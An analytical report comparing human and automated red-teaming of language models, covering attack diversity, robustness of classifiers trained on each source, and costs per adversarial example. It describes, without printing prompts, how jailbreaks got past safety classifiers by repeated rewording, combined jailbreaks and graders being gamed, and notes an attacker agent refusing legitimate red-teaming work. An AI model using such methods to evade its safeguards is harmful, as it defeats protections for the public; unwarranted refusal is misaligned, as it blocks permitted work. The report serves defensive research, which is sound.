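|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil and bounty participants | Tested through severity | Tested through the 54 groups | Not tested, because Anthropic chose the questions |
| GPT-Red and contestants | Tested through success | Not counted | Not tested, because the scenarios and goals were fixed |
| Tava (no human attackers) | Tested through embedding distance | Barely tested, with seven preset families | Not tested |
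| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (no human attackers) | Tested through similarity | Not counted | Not tested, because people chose even the held-out goals |

Machines have the clearest advantage in rewording requests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity test, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to reword a request so that the classifier would allow it. This is tedious for a person, but a program can continue until the budget runs out. Anvil's higher average in 21 of the 30 shared groups suggests that it usually carries out a known strategy better than people do.

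People may still find classes of attack that machines miss, but almost all of the evidence is the 18 human-only groups, which have the sampling problems described above. Some of the 30 shared groups may also have started with people, since researchers can supply Anvil with strategies. Tava's method could hardly have detected a new class. Every successful attack in the pooled counts matched one of the seven families closely enough to receive its label, even though the program had an "other" category.

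The third kind of creativity is almost untested, because comparing two attackers usually means fixing what counts as success, which can exclude some attacks. In the cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work, while the test's rules required the protected model to complete every step alone. Under those rules, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations and the experts in two.

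The rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but real attackers don't have to follow it. The experts had in effect pointed out a danger that the test wasn't designed to measure. A developer could see this as cheating or as the most useful finding of the exercise, depending on what it wanted to learn.

Machines have mostly searched for failures that people had already thought of. In the 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues, the attacker found thousands of replies containing phone numbers, but only after the researchers had thought to look for them. Language models now help write the goals for such searches. The larger model in NVIDIA's pipeline turns a general goal into specific examples, and in OpenAI's 2024 work a model brainstormed goals for the attacker. Both are steps toward the third kind of creativity, though people still decided what general kind of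 failure to look for.

A fairer test would give people and models access to a new product and its description, but no list of failures to look for. Both would submit possible failures, with a demonstration of each. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or a model had submitted a failure would judge whether it was real, serious and new to the developer. This would be harder to score than a fixed set of questions, because reviewers would sometimes disagree about which failures are serious.

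## How models trained on each source withstand new attacks

The range of failures in a training set matters because the trained model will face attacks it hasn't seen. Training on human-written attacks might protect a model against new human-written attacks but not model-generated ones, or the reverse. Most studies test only some of these cases, usually with one kind of new attacker.

### The ideal experiment

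Suppose a developer trains four copies of a model on equally large datasets. The first dataset contains only ordinary examples. In each of the others, 10,000 attacks with suitable responses replace some of the ordinary examples. People wrote all of these attacks in the second dataset, none in the third and half in the fourth. New attackers of both kinds then spend the same amount of time on each copy. These results are invented:

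| Attacks in the training data | New human attacks that succeed | New machine attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 by people | 20% | 50% |
| 10,000 by machines | 35% | 10% |
| 5,000 by each | 22% | 15% |

Training data from each source protects mainly against attacks from that same source. The copy trained on mixed data has the lowest average, though it isn't the best in either column. A test using only human or only machine attackers would favor the data written by the same kind of attacker.

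The attackers also need to see each copy's responses and adapt their attacks to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks almost always beat defenses trained on known attacks. Finally, all four copies should refuse about the same share of harmless requests, since a model can become very hard to attack by refusing almost everything.

### Machine imitations of human attacks

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether machine-written examples add anything to human ones. They took a BERT model trained on ordinary inference data and the 16,900 human-written examples from the first round of Adversarial NLI, then trained it further with examples from several generators. They tested it on rounds two and three, which people had written later against stronger models.

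Two of the generators learned from the first-round human examples. The simpler one takes a passage and a label and learns to write the sentence a person wrote for them. The other adds a small classifier that steers each word toward the intended label, and it mostly recombines phrases from those examples. One human example says that Nassau County's population increased from 2010 to 2016, and another mentions the Crystal Mountain Resort; the generator wrote that Crystal Mountain's population increased from 2010 to 2016. Both generators used T5, which was no better at the task than BERT, so any improvement was unlikely to come from a more capable model's knowledge.

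| Added to the ordinary data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Correct labels among the generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | – |
| Human examples and TextFooler's edits of them | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% |
| Human examples and steered imitations of ordinary data | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% | not given |
| Human examples and simple imitations of them | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% |
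| Human examples and steered imitations of them | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The model trained only on human examples was therefore no better than chance on the later rounds, and neither were the models in the next two rows. Only the imitations of human attacks clearly helped. (TextFooler's edits also did real damage on the first round.)

It is less clear what the model learned from the imitations. The RoBERTa model that never saw the passages scored higher than this model on both later rounds, so a model could reach these scores just by learning how writers tend to phrase each kind of answer. The label check also suggests this, because the simple imitations helped even though 61% of their labels were wrong. A generator asked to write a contradiction may copy the style of one without contradicting the passage, and a model trained on its output would learn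 to associate that style with the label. Testing the trained model without the passages would show how much of the gain came from learning phrasing.

The paper reports improvements with as few as 500 human examples, but about a thousand is a more realistic minimum given its results. With 500, the model scored 30.8% on round two, which is lower than without any imitations, and 32.6% on round three. Both scores are below chance. With 1,024, it scored 36.5% and 36.1%. This minimum seems to apply only to the generator, since the model had already trained on all of the first-round examples.

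On a second task, detecting hate speech, the steered imitations improved results by only 0.02 on each of the two later rounds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise.

An attack's success rate didn't predict its value for training. Among correctly labeled examples, TextFooler's edits fooled the BERT model trained on human-written data 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the steered imitations. But only training on the imitations made the model better at resisting later human attacks.

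This is a reason to be cautious about newer systems that reuse human jailbreaks. WildTeaming (Jiang et al., 2024) combines harmful requests with jailbreak tactics collected from the internet and has a language model write an attack from each combination. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the same material, with 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. WildTeaming picks combinations at random, whereas the newer system trains a small network to predict which ones will work and updates it after each attempt. A setting controls how much the network tries new combinations instead of repeating successful ones.

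Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that an automated red-teaming system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on three open models and found a wider range of requests that succeeded. These results measure attacks on models, not how well a model resists new attacks after training on the output. WildTeaming's creators had also already documented the kinds of attack that succeeded. The system may therefore produce a training set better suited to a particular target, but it probably wouldn't prepare a model for a new class of attack.

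### People against a retrained filter

The later rounds of Adversarial NLI were written before Sinha and colleagues trained their models, so the people who wrote the attacks couldn't respond to the new defenses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had people attack the retrained models directly. Their team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a filter for a story-writing model. The filter was supposed to block every continuation in which a character gets hurt, and an attack succeeded if an injury got through.

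The researchers collected three sets of attacks, one after another:

| Source | Training examples | Contained an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working without help | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases of the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlights the words that most affect the filter's score and suggests replacements that lower it. This automates much of the search that TextFooler does, but a person still decides whether the injury is still there. The paraphrases show why that decision matters. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the filter had classified as safe, and labelers found an injury in just one in five. The paraphrases outnumbered the tool-assisted examples by more than two to one but contained fewer real failures (about 2,600, compared with 3,000).

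Ziegler and colleagues trained four filters, adding one more source each time. They kept the total at 166,210 examples by removing ordinary ones, as in the ideal experiment. For the main test, they assigned each contractor a filter at random each day without revealing which one it was. Successful attacks took longer against each successive filter. A smaller experiment compared the first and last filters with and without the tool:

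| Average time per successful attack | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The filter that was also trained on GPT-3's paraphrases was harder to beat than the one trained only on the contractors' own attacks, which suggests that the machine-written variations helped. But no filter was trained on only the paraphrases or only the tool-assisted examples, so we can't rank the sources from this experiment.

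The filter improved without blocking more harmless story continuations. The first version blocked 25.5% of them, and the last blocked 24.5%. Such a high rate was acceptable only because the story-writing model could try again, and it would make a chat assistant almost useless.

Doubling the attackers' time is also a modest gain for a system meant never to fail. Most of the contractors' successful attacks were borderline, with injuries the reader had to infer. But after about an hour with the same tool, one of the researchers got the filter to accept a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. In a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler describes a very similar example that took around 40 minutes to find. The filter gave that example a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

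Ziegler attributes the contractors' weak attacks partly to their instructions. The contractors had to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged them to choose injuries that barely counted. The researchers also updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse simple tricks.

The filter may have mostly learned to recognize signs of an attack, which would be more worrying for adversarial training in general. Ziegler suspects this explains much of the measured improvement. Text from the rewriting tool often reads strangely, and a filter can learn to reject strange text without getting better at recognizing injuries. The longer times without the tool are some evidence against this, though the filter had also trained on attacks written without it.

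The experiment also had no machine attackers. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train one by rewarding it when two filters disagreed about a passage, but the filters often disagreed only because one had raised a false alarm, and the attacker's examples became repetitive. Automated attackers have improved greatly since then, so this failure is mostly of historical interest.

### Machine-written data against human attackers

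Anthropic has tested the opposite combination, in which a defense trained mostly on machine-written data faces human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to check a chat assistant's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People supply many of the ideas for the training data, including the "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies of each kind. Automated steps translate and reword these examples, and a language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.

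Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). Full success required a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and no participant found one. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, but had to combine several jailbreaks to do so.

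Many of the highest-scoring attacks also exploited the automated grading rather than the defense. Participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out long answers that earned points for general information. Human attackers paid according to an automated grader's scores can therefore find its mistakes, as trained machine attackers do.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so some of its robustness must have come from that strictness. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked 95% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the researchers assembled those jailbreaks automatically from known components, and nobody attacked this version live for the paper.

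People defeated similar classifiers in a public challenge. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 participants got past the first question, and four of them got past all eight. These four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Their jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than an unprotected model would give, probably because the four moved on as soon as an answer passed.

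Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a jailbreak as a serious failure if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Human attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Worked on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
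|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty program | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None in about 1,740 hours | 0.050% |

The differences among the last three versions are too small to interpret. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious failures on average, so finding only one in the production system doesn't show that it is stronger. Using automated tools and considerable effort, experts outside the bounty program also found jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system. Combined, however, the last three versions had eight serious failures in 993,000 attempts, less than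 half the first version's rate. Anthropic changed the questions and bounties over the same period, which may account for some of the drop.

The first big improvement seems to have come from changing what the classifier sees, rather than from a better data source. The original system checked the user's message and the assistant's reply separately, so an attacker could elicit a harmful reply that looked innocent by itself. The second version checks the reply together with the message. Cunningham and colleagues reused the input classifier for this without special training, and serious failures per attempt fell by half. If this change can matter that much, a comparison of human-written and model-generated training data has to keep the rest of the system the same.

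The later versions may also have trained on human-written attacks. For one test with stored human jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues used only those from people whose attacks were never in the training data. This is a good way to avoid rewarding a model for recognizing one person's style, but it suggests that other people's attacks were in the training data.

Anthropic has also combined the two sources. Its 2025 safeguards report describes an experiment that split about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's human attackers into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes to produce, so a company could use the method to respond quickly to a new jailbreak.

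Compared with the Adversarial NLI results, this is much stronger evidence that imitation can protect against later human attacks. But the same people may have contributed to both halves, and many of their later attacks may have built on their earlier ones. They also never got to attack the retrained classifier. Anthropic doesn't report results for training on the original human attacks alone, so it isn't clear how much the machine-written variations added.

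Machine-written training data doesn't make a defense safe from newer machine attackers either, as Anvil's success against Anthropic's classifiers shows.

### Whether mixed data does better

Most of the studies lack at least one important part of the ideal experiment. The table includes SynQA, WANLI and GPT-5.6 from earlier sections.

| Study | Training sources compared | Equal-sized training sets | New human attacks | New machine attacks |
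|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Human; human and machine | No | Stored | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Ordinary data, then three sources added in turn | Yes | Live | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Mostly machine | No comparison | Live, on the prototype | Stored, on the improved version |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mostly machine | No comparison | Live | None |
| SynQA | Human; human and machine | No | Live | None |
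| WANLI | Human; machine; both | No | Stored | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Machine attacks, with no human-only version | No comparison | Stored | Live |

Adding machine-written examples to human-written ones usually helps models withstand new attacks. The best evidence is SynQA's live test, in which crowdworkers fooled the model half as often after it had also trained on synthetic questions. Redwood's filter experiment also suggests this.

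There is less evidence on whether a mixture beats machine-written data alone. The WANLI experiments come closest to testing this. RoBERTa trained on both WANLI and Adversarial NLI did as well, or nearly as well, on the Adversarial NLI and HANS tests as RoBERTa trained on only the better source. The mixture was also larger than either source, so some of its advantage may come from size.

Mixing the two sources can also do harm if easy machine-written examples greatly outnumber the difficult human ones. This probably happened to the small model that Hosseini and colleagues trained on both GNLI and Adversarial NLI. Replacing ordinary data entirely with human adversarial data can hurt performance too, as Kaushik and colleagues found on outside datasets.

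For chat assistants and agents, the case for mixing human-written and model-generated attacks is mostly inferred from these older experiments. OpenAI has not published a comparison for GPT-5.6 that would show whether human attacks would have added anything to GPT-Red's.

None of these studies measures whether mixed data causes more needless refusals than either source alone. Evidence from individual systems suggests that the choice of harmless examples and the strictness of the threshold matter more than who wrote the attacks. To reduce refusals after the prototype, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds, but still used machine-written data.

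A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for particular users. The production system of 2026 refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but most people never ask about advanced biology. In Anthropic's experiment with variations on human attacks, the classifier went from blocking 17.9% of harmless graduate-level biology questions to blocking 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding harmless examples from advanced biology would reduce this rate. A fair comparison of human, machine and mixed data would therefore need to match refusal rates on questions close to the prohibited subject, where the classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

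## What each source costs

A usable adversarial example costs more than a single attempt because most attempts fail, some apparent successes are false, and many of the real ones are duplicates.

Let *g* be the cost of one attempt, *s* the share of attempts flagged as successful, *v* the cost of checking a flagged item, and *q* the share of flagged items that are valid. Getting one flagged item takes 1/*s* attempts on average, so it costs *g*/*s* to produce and *g*/*s* + *v* to produce and check. Only a share *q* of these items survive the check, so

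cost per valid example = (*g*/*s* + *v*) / *q*.

If only a share *d* of the valid examples are distinct, the developer has to divide by *d* as well. There may also be a fixed cost *F*, such as training an attacker, which adds *F*/*N* to each of *N* distinct examples:

cost per distinct example = (*g*/*s* + *v*) / (*q* × *d*) + *F*/*N*.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a version of *g*/*s*, dividing the average budget per goal by the success rate. This is a sensible measure of an attacker's costs, but a developer building a training set also has to pay for checking and duplicates.

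### A worked example

All the prices and rates in this table are invented.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (*g*) | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Share flagged as successful (*s*) | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of checking a flagged item (*v*) | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Share of flagged items that are valid (*q*) | 80% | 40% |
| Cost per valid example | $6.63 | $2.00 |
| Share of valid examples that are distinct (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
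| Cost per distinct example, before fixed cost | $7.36 | $6.67 |

A machine-generated attempt costs a hundredth as much as a human-written one, but a distinct machine-generated example is only 9% cheaper. If training the machine attacker costs $10,000, saving about $0.69 per distinct example recovers that money only after 14,400 distinct examples. If duplicates were counted, it would take about 2,200 examples.

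The result also depends heavily on the price of checking. Getting one distinct example takes about eight checks when a machine generates the examples and 1.4 when people write them, so the machine's examples are no longer cheaper once a check costs $0.40. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) paid crowdworkers $0.50 to evaluate a question. At that price, a distinct example would cost $8.33 from the machine and $7.64 from people.

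A developer can reduce this problem by removing duplicates before anyone checks them. If duplicates are equally common among valid and invalid items, the cost with the original $0.30 check is then $4.92 for model-generated data and $7.32 for human-written data. This only works for duplicates a program can recognize, which excludes attacks that look different but exploit the same weakness.

### What people have cost

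The pay rates in the randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues imply a cost of about $0.70 per question that fooled BERT. Workers wrote roughly 50,000 questions against BERT. The final datasets contain about 13,600 of these that fooled the model, most of them unchecked.

A stronger target model made the same kind of work far more expensive. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions to fool an ELECTRA model already trained on AdversarialQA and SynQA. Only 1.86% of the questions were valid and fooled the model, and each of these took a median of 4,863 seconds to write. At $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay, each would cost about $20 before bonuses and checking. Some of the increase from $0.70 comes from stricter validation, since three people checked every question.

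Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues then gave workers a question generator whose suggestions they could accept, edit or ignore. In the fastest setting, a program also suggested the answers and showed the questions most likely to fool the model first. The time needed to produce each valid question that fooled the model fell to 668 seconds, or about $2.80 at the same wage. This is the best controlled evidence on cost, because the target model and the checks stayed the same, but it compares people with and without a machine's help, not people against a machine working alone.

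The cheaper questions had mixed effects on model performance. The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions from each setting. Compared with unaided adversarial writing, the fastest setting raised F1 from 26.9 to 30.3 on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, but lowered it by more than three points on the MRQA collection of other datasets.

Having annotators work in groups doesn't seem to save money. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports that annotators working alone took almost 26 minutes per successful attack. Pairs took 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three took 74. The study produced only 45 successful attacks, so these figures are rough.

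The clearest crowdworker price for attacks on chat assistants still comes from Anthropic's 2022 project, which paid about $4.40 per attack that the crowdworker who wrote it considered successful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, reports only that the company tried to pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate for slower tasks, such as those with rejection sampling.

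### Prizes

Competitions look cheap by comparison. The prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues paid an average of $4.63 in prizes per successful attack. If the prize money is divided evenly among all attempts, each success cost about $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and $29 against Claude Opus 4.5.

Prize money doesn't measure the full cost of collecting attacks through a competition. Contestants can work for days and win nothing, and the organizers also have to build the scenarios and judge the entries. This applies to both the $37,500 in prizes reported by *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) and the $171,800 pool in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

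Prize rules also affect the kind of data a competition produces. In the competition run for *The Attacker Moves Second*, the winner received $8,000, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200. The $200 prizes rewarded shortening a working attack over finding a different one. The 2025 agent challenge awarded some of its prizes for the first successful attacks, which is probably a better way to pay for new ideas.

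Companies still pay for human-written attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its prompt-injection competition several times through August 2026, and several AI developers are co-sponsoring a larger three-week bounty. The report does not give the bounty's total prize money.

### What automated attacks have cost

Each attack by *AMT-X* (2026), an automated multi-turn attacker, cost $0.067, with $0.020 spent on the attacking model and $0.046 on the targets. The breakdown has no entry for judging, which can be the largest expense. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports spending $115.85 on two runs that took about 15.4 hours in total. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of that spending, even without any human checks, because three models judged every sample.

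The number of model calls also varies widely between methods. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) counts the calls that five automated methods made per starting request, excluding calls to the target. In the first stage of its tests, its own method made about 7 calls for writing and judging, while TAP, an older method that searches a tree of possible prompts, made about 45. A price per "automated attempt" therefore means little unless the method and models are also stated.

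*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates costs for current commercial models. The researchers, from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, built 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area.

| Target, July 2026 | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert-designed combinations |
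|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | 0 | 0 |

One experienced red teamer designed the combinations in the last column. Finding 385 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 by random search would cost about $22,000, at $58 each. The red teamer's help probably saved money, because it seems unlikely that designing and testing the 500 combinations cost more than that. However, the expert-designed attacks mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues conclude that they exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. In the formula, the expert raised *s* but may have done little to raise *d*.

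These prices aren't costs per training example, because one universal jailbreak works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in its subject area and could supply many examples that all share one trick. The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Two of the models resisted every attack in this test, but other attacks might still jailbreak them.

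### An operator's three hours

Some figures measure labor instead of money. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by Dreadnode that plans and runs attacks from plain-language instructions. One operator used it to test Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. The agent used 7,727 trials to carry out 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, or about 225 attacks per operator-hour.

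The reported 85% success rate is misleading. It matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial. The other 253 ended in refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. The attacks produced about 134 full jailbreaks per operator-hour.

Those 401 are only apparent successes, because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. If an expert earning $150 an hour spent two minutes checking each one, the review would take about 13 hours and cost about $2,000, compared with $450 for the operator's three hours. It would produce at most 401 examples, covering no more than 68 goals.

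Dheekonda and colleagues argue that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time an expert on the same task. They also acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. Dheekonda says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still do better at some tasks, including finding new exploit chains and attacking systems with little history of attacks.

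### $4 an hour against $150

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much wider gap in hourly costs. They put the cost of an automated safety researcher at roughly $4 an hour and said they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The task was to design training methods that fix known failures, such as giving in to jailbreaks, so these aren't prices for writing attacks.

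The $4 covers the use of the model that acts as the researcher, but not the graphics processor that trains the target model. An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of automated research, including model training, or $22 an hour. The tasks differ, but this suggests the omitted costs could be larger than the $4.

Hourly rates also don't account for how many hours each group works. Chen and colleagues ran five automated researchers on each failure for up to 48 hours, which would cost as much as $960 at $4 an hour. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each, which would cost at most $33,600, or $4,800 for each of the seven failures they worked on. At these maximums, human researchers cost five times as much per failure, compared with about 37 times as much per hour, before adding the cost of training.

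The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

### Why the published prices don't line up

| Source | Published or implied figure | What it leaves out |
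|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, 2021 | About $0.70 in pay per question that fooled BERT | Checks on most questions |
| Bartolo and colleagues, 2021 | 4,863 seconds per valid fooling question, or 668 with help | Wages and checkers' time |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | $4.40 per attack its author considered successful | Independent checks, engineering and computing |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | $4.63 in prizes per successful attack | Contestants' unpaid time and the organizers' costs |
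| *AMT-X*, 2026 | $0.067 per attack | Human checks and duplicates |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | $58 or $278 per universal jailbreak | Building the tools |
| Dheekonda and colleagues, 2026 | About 225 attacks per operator-hour | Model charges and expert review |
| GPT-Red, 2026 | Compute similar to a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement-learning stage | A dollar price and a count of distinct valid attacks |

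The $4.40 and $0.067 figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that machines are 66 times cheaper. The first is for a successful attack on a 2022 assistant, and the second is for any attack on different models in 2026. None of these studies gives every term in the formula for both people and a machine against the same target. The missing terms matter, because checking and duplicates nearly eliminated the machine's advantage in the worked example.

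Neither time nor query count can replace price as a measure of cost. Anvil took a day or two, while bounty participants took weeks or months, but a fast search can still be expensive. Counting queries makes human work look cheap even when each edit takes half an hour.

### What shifts the balance

Examples from both sources cost more when the target is harder to break. If real failures in the worked example become ten times rarer while false alarms stay as common, a distinct example costs about $71 from people and $58 from the machine. The larger saving per example covers the $10,000 fixed cost after about 770 examples instead of 14,400, which makes training an attacker easier to justify. This assumes that both success rates fall equally. If people adapt better to a new defense, as Scale AI's red teamers seemed to in 2024, people could become the cheaper source again.

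Lower model prices make model-generated examples cheaper, but only up to a point. Even if the model's attempts were free, checking would still cost $2.50 per distinct example in the original scenario. Once model prices are low, better judges would help more, because people would have fewer false successes to check.

Expert checking favors the source that produces fewer bad or repeated examples. If each check costs $20, a distinct example costs about $35 from people and $171 from a model. Removing duplicates before checking lowers these costs to about $32 and $54. The cost of expert checking matters most for subjects such as biological weapons, where a crowdworker can't tell whether a detailed answer is correct.

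Attacker models also often refuse to help with those subjects. If the machine refused half of its attempts and refusals cost as much as real attempts, each distinct example would cost $10.83 instead of $6.67. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the Dreadnode agent sometimes refuses legitimate red-teaming work, which the article gives as the reason for using a Kimi model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write their test requests, then had open models rate them because commercial models often refused. A developer with its own unrestricted model can avoid these refusals, but an outside tester may have to use a weaker attacker or pay a person.
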